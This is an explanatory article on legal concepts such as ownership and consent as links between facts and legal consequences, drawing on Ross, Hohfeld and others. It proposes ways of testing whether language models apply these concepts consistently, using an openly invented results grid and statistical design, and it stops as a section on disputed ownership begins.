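# Do language models apply legal concepts such as consent and ownership consistently?

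## How legal concepts link facts to consequences

Legal concepts such as ownership, consent, contract, marriage and citizenship link facts to legal effects. A person can come to own a bicycle by buying it, inheriting it or receiving it as a gift. The legal effects are much the same in each case: the owner may ride, lend or sell the bicycle, and may sue anyone who takes it. A concept that links facts to effects in this way is a *mediating concept* (legal theorists also write "intermediate concept" or "intermediary"). Its *grounds* are the facts that establish it, such as purchase or inheritance for ownership. Its *consequences* are the rights, duties, permissions and powers that follow once it applies.

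Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these words fluently when they answer legal questions, but they may not use them to link facts to consequences. For example, a model might treat an heir as the owner of a house when asked who may sell it, then ignore the inheritance when asked who can evict a squatter. Checking for this inconsistency requires some idea of what the link consists of, which legal philosophers have disagreed about since the 1950s.

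### A made-up word that shortens the rules

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1957) illustrated the problem in *Tû-tû* with an invented tribe, the Noît-cif. Members of the tribe believe that a person becomes tû-tû by breaking certain taboos, for example by meeting their mother-in-law, killing a totem animal or eating food meant for the chief. They imagine tû-tû as a dangerous force or infection, and anyone who is tû-tû has to go through a ceremony of purification.

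There is no such force, but the tribe can still reason with the word. If whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû, and whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification, then whoever eats the chief's food must undergo purification. The conclusion no longer contains the word. Ross compares this step to inferring x = z from x = y and y = z, which works whatever y stands for, even if it stands for nothing.

In Ross's version of the story, the tribe could do without the word "tû-tû". There are three grounds for being tû-tû and one consequence, so the tribe needs four rules with the word and only three without it. The word reduces the number of rules once there are more consequences. Bartosz Brożek's *On tû-tû* (2015) adds two, supposing that a tû-tû person is also unfit for combat and unfit for hunting. With the word, the tribe now needs six rules, three leading from the grounds to tû-tû and three from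 tû-tû to the consequences. Without it, each of the three grounds needs its own rule for each of the three consequences, which makes nine.

Connecting m grounds to n consequences takes m + n rules with a linking word and m × n without one. Both totals are four when there are two of each, but the gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Suppose a legal system has ten ways of acquiring ownership (purchase, gift, inheritance, long possession and so on) and attaches twelve consequences to being an owner. Lawyers can state the law in 22 rules if they have the word "ownership", but they need 120 if they don't. If the legislature then recognises an eleventh way of becoming an owner, they have to add one rule with the word or twelve without it.

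Ross gives examples of the rules that the longer version would contain. If a person has lawfully bought a thing, a court will order others who hold it to hand it over. If a person has inherited a thing, a court will award damages against anyone who culpably damages it. If a person has acquired a thing by prescription (possessing it for long enough) and then fails to repay a loan, the creditor can recover the debt from that thing. Each rule pairs one ground with one consequence, and a full statement of the law would have to include every other pairing. Ross lays the pairings out as a table of facts against consequences, a layout that a researcher can also use for a grid of test questions. He then redraws the table with a single letter O in the middle and arrows running from the facts to the O and from the O to the consequences.

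Legal concepts outside property law follow the same pattern, including a lender's claim to repayment, territory in international law, marriage in family law, citizenship in constitutional law and the status of a civil servant.

### Whether "ownership" refers to anything

Ross concluded from this that tû-tû is "of course nothing at all, a word devoid of any meaning whatever" (quoted by Brożek from the English text), and that the same is true of "ownership", "claim" and "right". He thought these words refer to nothing and are useful only for presenting the rules in a shorter and tidier form.

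Ross considers what "ownership" could refer to in two rules: if someone has bought a thing, that person has ownership of it; if someone has ownership of a thing, that person can demand it back from others. If "ownership" means the consequences in the first rule and the grounds in the second, each rule makes sense separately, but the two no longer combine because the term connecting them has changed its meaning. If it means the grounds in both, the first rule is empty, since it means only that someone who has bought a thing has bought it, inherited it or acquired it in some other way. If it means the consequences in both, the second rule is empty. Since no substitution keeps both rules informative and lets them combine, Ross concludes that the word has no reference of its own, and he adds that the inference would be just as valid with "old cheese" in its place.

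Ross held that the sentence "Anna owns the bicycle" does refer to something as a whole, namely the facts that made Anna the owner combined with the legal consequences now open to her. People can therefore argue sensibly about whether it is true, either from the facts (she bought the bicycle) or from the consequences (she can demand it back). In Ross's story, a Swedish missionary scolds the tribe for talking about tû-tû at all. The missionary represents the jurist Vilhelm Lundstedt, who held that anyone who speaks of rights is talking about something that does not exist. Ross shared this disbelief, but he still wanted lawyers to keep words such as "ownership" because they are useful for stating rules.

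Brożek replies that the argument, if it worked, would apply to almost any word. Suppose that for the Noît-cif lions, tigers and albino animals are totem animals, and that totem animals should receive sacrifices. "Totem animal" then links grounds to a consequence, and Ross's substitutions fail on it just as they did on "tû-tû". Yet Ross treated "totem animal" as an ordinary word for ordinary things. The same problem arises for "food", given a rule that a mango counts as food and a norm that members of the community should share food. By Ross's argument, any term that has a partial definition and also triggers a norm would refer to nothing.

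Brożek also suggests that a rule for what makes someone tû-tû partly defines the word, so it is true by virtue of meaning, whereas a rule for what should happen to tû-tû people is a norm that the tribe might not have had. On this view, Ross was wrong to object when a candidate meaning left one of the rules empty, because a definition is supposed to be empty in that sense.

The objection shows that Ross's argument fails as a proof. It does not show that ownership is a thing in the world, and Brożek does not say that it does. Ross's argument still supports the more modest point that someone who believes only in physical objects and human behaviour can keep using the word "ownership" without contradiction. Whether one believes there is more to ownership than that depends on a prior view about what exists, which the argument does not supply.

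The Swedish philosopher Anders Wedberg published the same idea as Ross in the same year, 1951, and worked out the comparison of m + n with m × n. But he said only that the linking term has no *independent* meaning, not that it has no meaning at all. Lindahl and Odelstad (2006), in *Intermediate Concepts in Normative Systems*, think this difference matters a great deal. A word's meaning can consist entirely in its use in rules that connect it to facts on one side and to legal positions on the other. It would then be wrong to call the word meaningless or to look for an object it names.

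### Meaning as a place in a network of inferences

Sartor (2009), in *Understanding and Applying Legal Concepts*, develops that middle position. He works out the meaning of a legal term from the rules that contain it and the inferences they allow, rather than assuming a meaning beforehand and reading the rules in its light. A legal concept is then a node in a network, where some inferences lead into it from facts and others lead out of it to further legal effects. Sartor also separates understanding a concept from accepting the rules that constitute it. Understanding "tû-tû" means knowing what would follow from what if the tribe's rules were in force, while accepting it means believing that they are in force somewhere. An anthropologist who studies the Noît-cif therefore has to understand the concept but does not have to accept it.

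A device that the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap developed for theoretical terms in science makes the separation exact. Write T(C) for all the rules containing the concept C, taken together. Now put a variable in place of C and assert only that something fits the rules:

∃X T(X)

For the tribe, this says that there is some condition X which people enter by eating the chief's food, killing a totem animal or meeting a mother-in-law, and which obliges them to undergo purification. A second statement ties the word to whatever fits:

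∃X T(X) → T(C)

Someone who accepts only the second statement knows what C means without endorsing any of the rules. Accepting the first statement as well commits them to the rules themselves, T(C).

Some words in ordinary language also link facts to consequences. Lindahl and Odelstad discuss an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, the old slur "Boche". The ground for applying it is that a person is German, and the consequence is that the person is barbarous and unusually prone to cruelty. People who refuse to use the word understand it, but they refuse because they reject the step from the ground to the consequence.

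Legal systems differ in how a person becomes an owner and in what an owner may do, so a question that tests a language model on ownership has a definite answer only if it is clear whose rules apply. A model that gives one answer under Danish law and another under English law may be applying both sets of rules correctly. A model that can recite what "ownership" means has shown only that it understands the concept. To apply the concept to a case, it must also treat a particular system's rules as binding there.

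### Facts, links and legal positions

Lindahl and Odelstad picture a legal system as three columns, with facts on the left, consequences such as obligations, claims and powers on the right, and the concepts that link them in the middle. These linking concepts include ownership, valid contract, citizenship, guardianship and crime. Lindahl and Odelstad point out that a picture with only facts and consequences leaves out most of the concepts lawyers work with. Their worked example is valid contract. The facts are that the parties made an agreement, were of sound mind, and did not use force or deceit. The consequences are claims, duties and powers, which depend on what the parties agreed.

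Their formal theory defines the middle column precisely. A concept m links facts to legal positions when it has a *weakest ground* and a *strongest consequence*. The weakest ground is a factual condition g that implies m, under the rules of the system, and is implied by every other factual condition that implies m. The strongest consequence is a legal position c that follows from m and implies every other legal position that follows from m. For ownership, the weakest ground is that at least one of a long list of conditions holds: the person bought the thing, inherited it, took something that nobody owned, or made something valuable out of worthless material. The strongest consequence is everything that holds of an owner as such. A fact f then leads by way of m to a legal position p exactly when f implies g and c implies p.

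In Ross's diagram every ground leads to every consequence, but only because he left out the consequences that follow from a single ground. Real legal systems have many of these. For example, someone who buys a defective bicycle will often have a claim against the seller, while someone who inherits it has no seller to claim against. Lindahl and Odelstad therefore treat purchase, inheritance and the other grounds as links too, each with its own consequences, and assign to ownership only the consequences that follow however the owner acquired the thing. A model that treats buyers and heirs differently is inconsistent only if the difference concerns these shared consequences.

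A consequence in one part of the law can also be a ground in another. For example, a valid contract of sale helps to establish ownership, and ownership helps to establish that someone else's taking of the property was theft. In trade-secret law, typical fact patterns (factors) similarly support more abstract considerations (concerns) that bear on the verdict.

### What an owner has

So far, the consequences of ownership have been an unsorted list. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) gave lawyers a way to sort them. He complained that courts kept confusing legal relations with the facts that create them, and that ambiguous legal terms contributed to the confusion. "Property" may mean a piece of land or a legal interest in it. "Contract" may mean the agreement, which is a ground, and in the next sentence the resulting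 obligation, which is a consequence.

Hohfeld called the facts that change legal relations "operative facts". He noticed that some legal words, such as "possession", "capacity" and "domicile", when used carefully, each cover widely varying sets of these facts that have the same legal effect. He also saw that facts are operative at a certain level of generality. For example, if a careless owner's dog bites someone, the claim is the same whether the dog was Jim or Dick.

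Hohfeld argued that lawyers use the word "right" for four separate legal consequences. Each is a relation between two people, so each has a counterpart. A *claim* is a right that someone else act or refrain from acting, and the other person has a duty to do so. A *liberty*, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty, so the other person has no claim to the contrary. A *power* is the ability to change someone's legal position, and that person has what Hohfeld called a liability. An *immunity* is protection against such a change, and the other person is under a disability, meaning they lack the power to make it.

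*Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) uses an example from the legal theorist Nigel Simmonds to show how the four fit together in land ownership. The land is Blackacre, law teachers' traditional name for an imaginary plot.

| The owner's position | What it means on Blackacre | Everyone else's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Others must keep off unless the owner consents | Duty to keep off |
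| Liberty | The owner may walk across the land | No claim that the owner stay off it |
| Power | The owner can sell the land | Liability to have their own legal positions changed by the sale |
| Immunity | Nobody else can sell the owner's land | Disability, meaning that they lack the power to sell it |

Markovich and colleagues explain that, for Hohfeld, an owner has the same claim separately against each other person, and the "right against the world" is the whole collection of these claims. This is his answer to critics who say that a scheme built on pairs of people suits contracts but fits ownership badly, because an owner's rights hold against everyone. An owner who uses the power to sell transfers the whole collection to the buyer. Everyone else, including the former owner, then owes the buyer the duty to keep off.

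A person can hold some of the four positions without the others. A tenant, for example, may have the liberty to walk on the land and the claim that strangers keep off, but no power to sell it. A researcher who asks a model only who may use a thing therefore tests liberties and leaves claims, powers and immunities untested.

### Consent as a link

The owner's claim in the table is conditional, because others must keep off *unless the owner consents*. Consent is itself a mediating concept, and it typically makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A visitor who walks across Blackacre with the owner's consent does not trespass. Similarly, a surgeon's incision is not a battery if the patient consents to it, and a borrower who rides off on the bicycle does no wrong if the lender has consented.

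In Hohfeld's terms, the visitor starts with a duty to keep off. The owner has the power to end that duty by consenting, and the visitor then has a liberty to enter. Hohfeld describes a similar change in the law of self-defence. If one person puts another in fear of bodily harm, the victim's ordinary duty not to use force against the attacker is replaced by a liberty to use enough force to repel the attack. The operative fact that removes the attacker's protection is the attack, whereas in consent it is the claim-holder's decision to give up the claim.

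Like ownership, consent can be established by many kinds of facts. A person can give it by saying yes, by signing or, in many settings, by a gesture such as holding out an arm for an injection. Some of the relevant facts are absences, which Hohfeld called negative operative facts. His example was that one party to a contract did not wilfully mislead the other about something important. Similarly, a yes usually has to come from someone who is capable of deciding, and force or certain kinds of deceit can undo it. It is hard to say which kinds of deceit do so, and fields of law differ on this.

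Consent usually has narrower consequences than ownership. An owner has rights against everyone, and those rights cover almost any use of the thing. Consent usually permits a particular person to do a particular act. An invitation to dinner, for example, does not allow the guest to stay overnight. The consequences of consent therefore depend partly on what someone agreed to, much as they do with a contract. A test of consent has to cover both what the person agreed to and whether the consent was valid.

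### What the concept adds in a new case

Ross also claimed that a mediating concept only makes the rules shorter to state. Brożek thinks it does more than that, and gives two reasons.

The first is coherence, by which Brożek means that a set of rules is consistent, that its members combine to yield further conclusions, and that the set can't be split without losing information. The tribe's original four rules are coherent in this sense, because each taboo rule combines with the purification rule to yield conclusions that are lost if the rules are separated. The three direct rules that do without tû-tû are fewer, but no two of them combine to yield a further conclusion, so they can be separated without losing information. Brożek suggests, as a likely connection and not as a finding, that people understand, learn and remember a coherent set of rules more easily. That is plausible, but Ross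 could accept all of it, since a good way of presenting rules should make them easy to learn.

The second reason, that a concept helps people extend existing rules to new cases, is harder to reconcile with Ross's view. Someone in the tribe might kill an animal that is not a totem animal but belongs to a kind that the tribe kills only once a year, at a special ceremony, and that is the chief's only source of meat. No existing rule covers the case. Brożek argues that the elders would have to invent a rule from nothing if they lacked the concept of tû-tû. Because they have it, they can see that the killing resembles both killing a totem animal and eating the chief's food, and they will probably order purification. Similarly, a legislature writing intellectual property law can adapt its rules about owning land and movable goods to inventions and books, and reuse the existing solutions and justifications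 that come with those rules.

But the elders cannot reach their answer from the rules alone, because the dead beast is neither a totem animal nor food already prepared for the chief. They also need some view of what the listed grounds have in common, perhaps that each is an offence against something sacred or against the chief. The tribe's belief that tû-tû is a contamination supplies such a view, but Ross set that belief aside as superstition. Ownership has more respectable views available, such as that it rewards work or settles who controls a thing, and lawyers argue about which of them matters when a new kind of object comes along.

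The two theories therefore call for different tests of a language model. If ownership is only shorthand, a test only needs to check whether the model applies the rules correctly. A model that has learned all 120 direct rules is as good as one that works with 22, as long as the law doesn't change. The shorthand theory also covers one kind of new case, in which a rule is added. If a model is told that a new statute makes whoever salvages a dead satellite its owner, it should immediately deduce from that rule and the twelve old ones that the salvager can sell the satellite, lend it and recover it from a thief.

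If the concept has content of its own, a competent user should also be able to say something sensible when no rule has settled whether the new ground counts. For instance, someone might ask whether a player owns a sword that took two hundred hours to earn in an online game. A model that understands ownership should be able to compare those hours with the grounds the law already recognises, and to notice that the game company can delete the sword at any time. Good lawyers could disagree about the answer, so a researcher cannot simply mark it right or wrong as one can with the satellite.

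## What consistent application of a concept requires

A question like the one about the salvaged satellite has a right answer, so a single reply can show whether a model has applied the rule. Testing whether the model applies ownership consistently takes several questions, and researchers do not agree on what to look for. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly accepted definition of consistency. Some researchers wrote a definition to suit their own experiment, others gave none, and some of the definitions contradicted each other.

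### Four meanings of "consistent"

Suppose Anna inherits a canoe from her aunt and a neighbour takes it. A researcher asks a model whether Anna can demand it back, and under ordinary property law she can. The model's answers could be consistent in four ways:

- *Repeat stability* means giving the same answer each time the researcher asks the identical question.
- *Invariance* means keeping the answer when only the wording or legally irrelevant details change, for example when the canoe is green or the aunt becomes an uncle.
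- *Sensitivity* means changing the answer, in the right direction, when a legally relevant fact changes. If the aunt had sold the canoe to a friend before she died, Anna never inherited it and can't demand it back.
- *Consistent linking* means tying the same grounds to the same consequences through the concept. If Anna's inheritance makes her the owner when she wants the canoe back, it should also make her the owner when she wants to sell it, and she should have the same owner's rights as someone who bought a canoe.

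A model can pass any of these tests and fail another. One that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable and invariant, but it wrongly answers that Anna can demand the canoe back after her aunt has sold it. One that answers "no" whenever the canoe is green may be stable and may respond correctly to the aunt's sale, but is not invariant. A model that answers "yes" in seven runs out of ten, whether Anna bought, inherited or built the canoe, is unstable but treats the grounds alike. A model could also answer every version of the question about demanding the canoe back correctly and still answer that an heir cannot sell it, a failure that more questions about demanding it back would never reveal.

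Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and repeat stability depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. With *deterministic decoding*, the model always takes the likeliest word, so the same question should produce the same answer. A stable model can still fail to be invariant, because rewording the question can change its answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models with deterministic decoding on factual and mathematical questions, after checking that every rewording kept the meaning. In the worst result, 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. The study did not test legal questions.

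At ordinary settings, a model may not even give the same answer when asked the same question again. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked small models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. The models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, even at low temperatures, although medium-sized models seemed much steadier. Consistency across repeats also matters to law for its own sake. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that high-stakes decisions could become more arbitrary if they involve systems whose outputs vary randomly.

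Other researchers also distinguish repeating a prompt from rewording it, but use different terms. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) distinguishes "randomness inconsistency" from "paraphrase inconsistency", while *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "repeatability" and "reproducibility". Among the types that Novikova and colleagues list, *transitive consistency* is the nearest to consistent linking. It means that a model that accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z should also accept that X implies Z. Ross's tribe reasons this way from eating the chief's food to purification. But transitive consistency concerns one chain at a time, whereas consistent linking requires every ground of ownership to lead to the same shared consequences.

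### When the ground should stop mattering

Consistent linking has an exact definition. Once it is settled that Anna owns the canoe, how she came to own it should make no further difference to her rights as an owner. Write C for a consequence, M for the mediating concept and G for the ground:

P(C | M, G) = P(C | M)

The left side is the probability that the model accepts the consequence, given that the concept applies and that a particular ground established it. The right side leaves out the ground. For example, if a model accepts in 95 runs out of 100 that an owner can sell a canoe, it should do so about equally often whether the owner bought, inherited or built it. In statistical terms, the consequence is *conditionally independent* of the ground, given the concept. The equation has to hold for every ground and for every consequence that the law attaches to ownership as such.

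A model can satisfy the equation and still be wrong. If it denies that any owner can sell anything, it treats all grounds alike. The model that always answers "yes" satisfies the equation too, because both sides equal one. A test therefore needs a second condition, that the concept makes a difference:

P(C | M) > P(C | not M)

Someone who has borrowed a canoe has no right to sell it, so a model that applies the concept of ownership consistently should accept a sale by the owner far more often than a sale by the borrower.

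The researcher also has to decide how to establish that the concept applies. The simplest way is to state it in the prompt, as in "Anna inherited the canoe and now owns it. Can she sell it?" Any effect of the inheritance on the answer is then a failure of linking. But this makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to infer ownership from the inheritance. The alternative is to give only the facts and ask the model both who owns the canoe and whether Anna can sell it. If both questions are in the same conversation, the first answer may influence the second. Using separate conversations prevents this, but then the researcher can only compare how often the model gives each answer.

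The same condition applies at each link of a longer chain. *Stratification of normative systems with intermediaries* (Lindahl and Odelstad, 2011) traces one such chain from a written contract through purchase and ownership to the power to dispose of the thing. Once we have established that Anna purchased the canoe, the wording of her contract should affect whether she owns it only if the law makes that wording relevant to ownership.

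### A grid of grounds and consequences

A researcher can test the definition by turning Ross's table of facts against consequences into a grid of questions. The grid below pairs three grounds for owning a canoe (buying it, inheriting it and making it from one's own materials) with four consequences, one for each of Hohfeld's positions. As the owner, Anna may use the canoe (a liberty), can demand it back from someone who takes it (a claim), can sell it (a power), and remains the owner if a neighbour tries to sell it without her permission (an immunity).

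Each prompt describes how Anna got the canoe, leaves out the word "owner" and asks about one consequence. The figures are invented. They give the percentage of runs in which each of three imaginary models accepts the consequence. Accepting it is the right answer in every cell.

| Imaginary model | Ground | Use it | Demand it back | Sell it | Remain owner after neighbour's sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
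| A | Purchase | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A | Inheritance | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A | Making | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | Purchase | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| B | Inheritance | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| B | Making | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| C | Purchase | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | Inheritance | 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| C | Making | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Model A has a failed row. It gives Anna few of an owner's rights when she made the canoe herself, so it probably misapplies making something as a ground for owning it. The researcher can check this by also asking the model who owns the canoe. If it seldom names Anna, it is misapplying the ground. If it usually names Anna but still denies her the rights, the error is in how it links ownership to its consequences.

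Model B fails in the column for the neighbour's sale. It often gets that consequence wrong however Anna acquired the canoe, so it misunderstands the consequence itself. Its answers are legally wrong but satisfy the equation, because they don't depend on how she acquired it.

Model C fails in only one cell, on whether someone who inherits the canoe can sell it. Its other answers about inheritance suggest that it treats heirs as owners, and its answers about purchase and making suggest that it applies the rule that owners can sell. It seems to fail at combining the two. A researcher who asked only about buyers, or only about demanding the canoe back, would miss this failure.

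A model that always answered "yes" would score 100 in every cell, so the grid also needs rows in which Anna is not the owner. If she has borrowed the canoe for the weekend, for example, she may use it but not sell it, so the right answers in that row differ from column to column.

### Telling a broken link from noise

Real results are less tidy than these, and a low score in one cell may be chance. A regression can separate the three patterns. Its usual form for yes-or-no answers predicts the log-odds of a "yes", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of "yes" answers to "no" answers:

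log-odds of "yes" = baseline + effect of ground + effect of consequence + interaction

The regression accounts for a failed row through the effect of the ground and a failed column through the effect of the consequence. The *interaction* is whatever remains in a particular cell after both effects. Judging by the other cells, Model C should answer "yes" about 90% of the time when asked whether an heir can sell, which is odds of nine to one. It actually does so 40% of the time, which is odds of two to three. The expected odds are 13.5 times the actual odds, and only an interaction can account for the gap. A grid with three grounds and four consequences has (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 independent interaction terms.

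This regression can give a false alarm when a row and a column are both weak. Suppose a model treats makers as owners half as often as it does buyers, and accepts that owners can sell half as often as it accepts their other rights. If the normal rate of "yes" answers is 90%, the weak row and the weak column each drop to 45%. When asked whether a maker can sell, a model that reasons through ownership and never gives these rights to non-owners should answer "yes" 22.5% of the time, half of 45%. A log-odds regression without an interaction predicts about 7%, so the regression would report an interaction even though the model reasons through ownership. Using the logarithm of the "yes" rate instead of the log-odds solves the problem in this example. Another solution is to ask who owns the canoe in every run and analyse only the runs in which the model names Anna. In those runs, the ground should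 have no effect.

Smaller gaps take more repeats to detect. One way to test Model C is to compare heirs with buyers on two questions, selling the canoe and demanding it back. With the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, a researcher needs about 16 repeats in each of the four cells for an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 90% to 40%. If the failed cell were at 70% instead, each cell would need about 95 repeats, and at 80% about 340. Checking every cell for a gap raises the risk of a false alarm, so the researcher should test all the interactions together before singling one out.

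Studies of other subjects have found similar numbers for large effects. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that models recommend, calculated that ten repeats give only a 43% to 63% chance of detecting a large effect in a single comparison, and that reaching 80% takes 15 to 25 repeats. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) found that its estimates of model behaviour settled after about 20 samples per question, and used 30 to be safe.

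Fewer repeats are enough to find a model's usual answer. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused various requests. A single run matched the majority of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs were enough for 95% agreement. Measuring an interaction takes more repeats because it is a difference between two differences, so the random error in all four rates adds up.

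Repeating one prompt also gives little evidence about other prompts. If Model C fails on a story about an aunt and a canoe, the cause could be something odd in that story. Each cell therefore needs several vignettes (short written scenarios), and the analysis should separate variation between vignettes from variation between repeats. Statisticians use *mixed models* for this. *The Dice Roll Method* used one and found that the effect of the question's language depended on the language model, which a simpler analysis of averages had missed.

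With deterministic decoding, repeating a prompt adds almost no information, so the researcher needs more vignettes instead. High temperatures, by contrast, may exaggerate inconsistency by making a model produce words it normally wouldn't, as Novikova and colleagues note. Kolt and colleagues suggest that evaluations may need to cover several temperatures.

### When the law itself is not uniform

The main objection to this is that law does not use its own concepts uniformly. In 1933 the American jurist Walter Wheeler Cook warned lawyers against assuming that a word has the same scope in every legal rule that contains it. Rules serve different purposes, so the same word may need to cover more in one rule than in another.

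The same legal phrase can cover different things in different rules, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Yates v. United States* (2015). John Yates, a fisherman, had his crew throw undersized red grouper overboard after an officer had measured them. Prosecutors charged him under a law that forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress had passed the law after the Enron accounting scandal. In the lead opinion, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg concluded that "tangible object" in this law covers only things used to record or preserve information, so it does not cover fish. But in the rule that lets defendants inspect the prosecution's evidence, "tangible objects" includes any physical evidence, so the same fish could count as tangible objects there. Four justices dissented, so even expert lawyers may disagree about when a phrase changes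 its scope.

The opinion lists several other terms whose meaning varies within a single statute or code: "age" in a statute on age discrimination, "employee" in the main federal statute on employment discrimination, and "wages paid" in the tax code. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "guarantee", which is associated with a debtor's security in banking law, a contractor's promise to perform in construction law, and the collection of public debts in administrative law. The meaning of ownership also varies, since tax law can treat a company that leases a machine from another firm for most of the machine's working life as its owner, even though the other firm keeps the legal title.

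A model would make a legal mistake if it gave words such as "consent" and "ownership" the same meaning in every field of law. *LexGenius* (2025), a benchmark of legal skills, therefore includes the ability to adapt a term's meaning to the field of law.

The ground can also matter after ownership is settled. Suppose Anna's brother gives her the canoe when he can't pay his debts, and he goes bankrupt a few months later. In many legal systems, the official who gathers his assets for the creditors can have the gift undone and take the canoe. If Anna had paid a fair price, she could normally keep it. She owned the canoe before the bankruptcy in either case, but her ownership was less secure if it came from a gift. A model that answers correctly will therefore violate the equation if the grid includes a column for the brother's bankruptcy.

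On Lindahl and Odelstad's account, the risk of losing the canoe to creditors is a consequence of the gift, not of ownership, so the equation does not apply to it. But someone still has to decide which consequences all owners share.

A test can settle this by fixing the legal rule in the prompt. The researcher might instruct the model to apply only the following rules. A person who buys a thing, inherits it, receives it as a gift or makes it from their own materials owns it. An owner can sell it. If the giver goes bankrupt within two years, creditors can reclaim a gift, but they can't reclaim a thing that someone bought at a fair price. If R stands for these rules, the condition becomes:

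P(C | M, G, R) = P(C | M, R)

This requirement applies to every consequence that R attaches to ownership as such. A model should give the same answer about selling whether the owner bought the property or received it as a gift, but different answers about the brother's bankruptcy. The bankruptcy column therefore tests whether the model takes account of how the owner acquired the property, and a model that always ignores this will fail.

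The same method works for words whose meanings vary between fields. One prompt could define "employee" to include people who have left the company, and another could exclude them. The model should link grounds to consequences consistently under each definition and change its answer about a former employee when the definition changes.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) found that models did not reliably follow the Bluebook, an intricate American manual of legal citation, even when the prompt included the relevant rules. A model that fails a test case may therefore have trouble following written rules in general, so the researcher should first check that it can apply each rule separately.

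The prompt also has to make clear when the rules apply. *When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model sees examples of an artificial rule and then gets a question that the real-world rule should govern. The model fails if it applies the artificial rule. In a grid with invented property rules, the model may make the opposite error and apply the real law it learned in training.

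Every cell should contain the same set of rules, even those irrelevant to the question. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) points out that a model may interpret a rule differently when it appears among others. In one example, a Claude model checking for violations of a whole ruleset reported none, although a rule on regulated advice had been violated. Lawyers also read rules in light of one another, but statutes usually spell out how their rules interact. A model may combine rules in ways nobody specified.

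When the prompt supplies the rules, the test measures whether a model can use a link it has been given, while ordinary users rely on whatever link the model makes unaided. Running the grid again with only the legal system named would help to separate these two abilities. If the cell for selling an inherited canoe fails only in the second run, the model can combine the rules when given them but does not reliably recall or apply them on its own.

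### The nearest published tests

As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to pair every ground of a legal concept with every consequence, though several cover part of this. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide ownership among rival claimants, which tests the grounds of ownership but not its consequences. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests whether models can trace how factors in trade-secret cases support more abstract concerns.

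*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a properly crossed design, but with different variables. In one vignette, a household bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Visitors arrive in dirty boots, in brand-new shoes, barefoot with clean feet, or barefoot with very dirty feet, so the four cases cover every combination of breaking or respecting the rule's wording and breaking or respecting its purpose. Both variables are grounds for judging whether the visitor broke the rule, and the design does not cross them with the consequences of breaking it.

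*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model applies one concept the same way across prompts. Mancoridis and Hitzig had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce something that depended on a concept and then judge their own work. For instance, a model might be asked to write a valid example of a concept and then, in a second prompt, to say whether that example was valid. The tests covered 491 concepts from general, medical, financial and professional benchmarks.

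Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the scores for chance, so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect agreement. On average, the models scored 0.89 when judging a valid example they had written, but only 0.60 when judging a list of true examples. Random variation explains little of this. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, and 92.3% of the runs matched the most common verdict for that test.

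In many of these tests the consistent answer is to approve the earlier output, so a model that approves everything would do well. This is the weakness that the rows for non-owners are meant to fix. Correcting for chance does not remove it, because the correction adjusts for guessing rather than for always agreeing. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency to agree from real consistency.

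They also compared the scores with medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for how well each model answered ordinary medical questions, but this comparison included only ten models. Within a single model, being more consistent about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

The association also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the twelve tests. In that test, a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then either endorses or rejects it. A model that readily endorses its own incomplete reasoning may also give medical advice that leaves out a warning, so agreeing too easily, rather than consistency, may explain part of the association.

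## Ownership: how models divide disputed property

Anna's canoe had one obvious owner, so the questions about it had right answers. Ownership is harder to settle when two people have different grounds for claiming the same thing, as when one supplied the wood for a canoe and the other carved it. How a person or a language model judges such disputes shows how much weight they give to each ground. Psychologists have long asked people to judge these disputes, and in 2026 Xiao and colleagues gave 42 of them to both people and language models.

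### How people settle competing claims

People often judge who owns something without seeing a contract or receipt. They may favour whoever had it first, whoever worked on it, whoever supplied the materials, whoever bought it or received it as a gift, or whoever neighbours treat as the owner.

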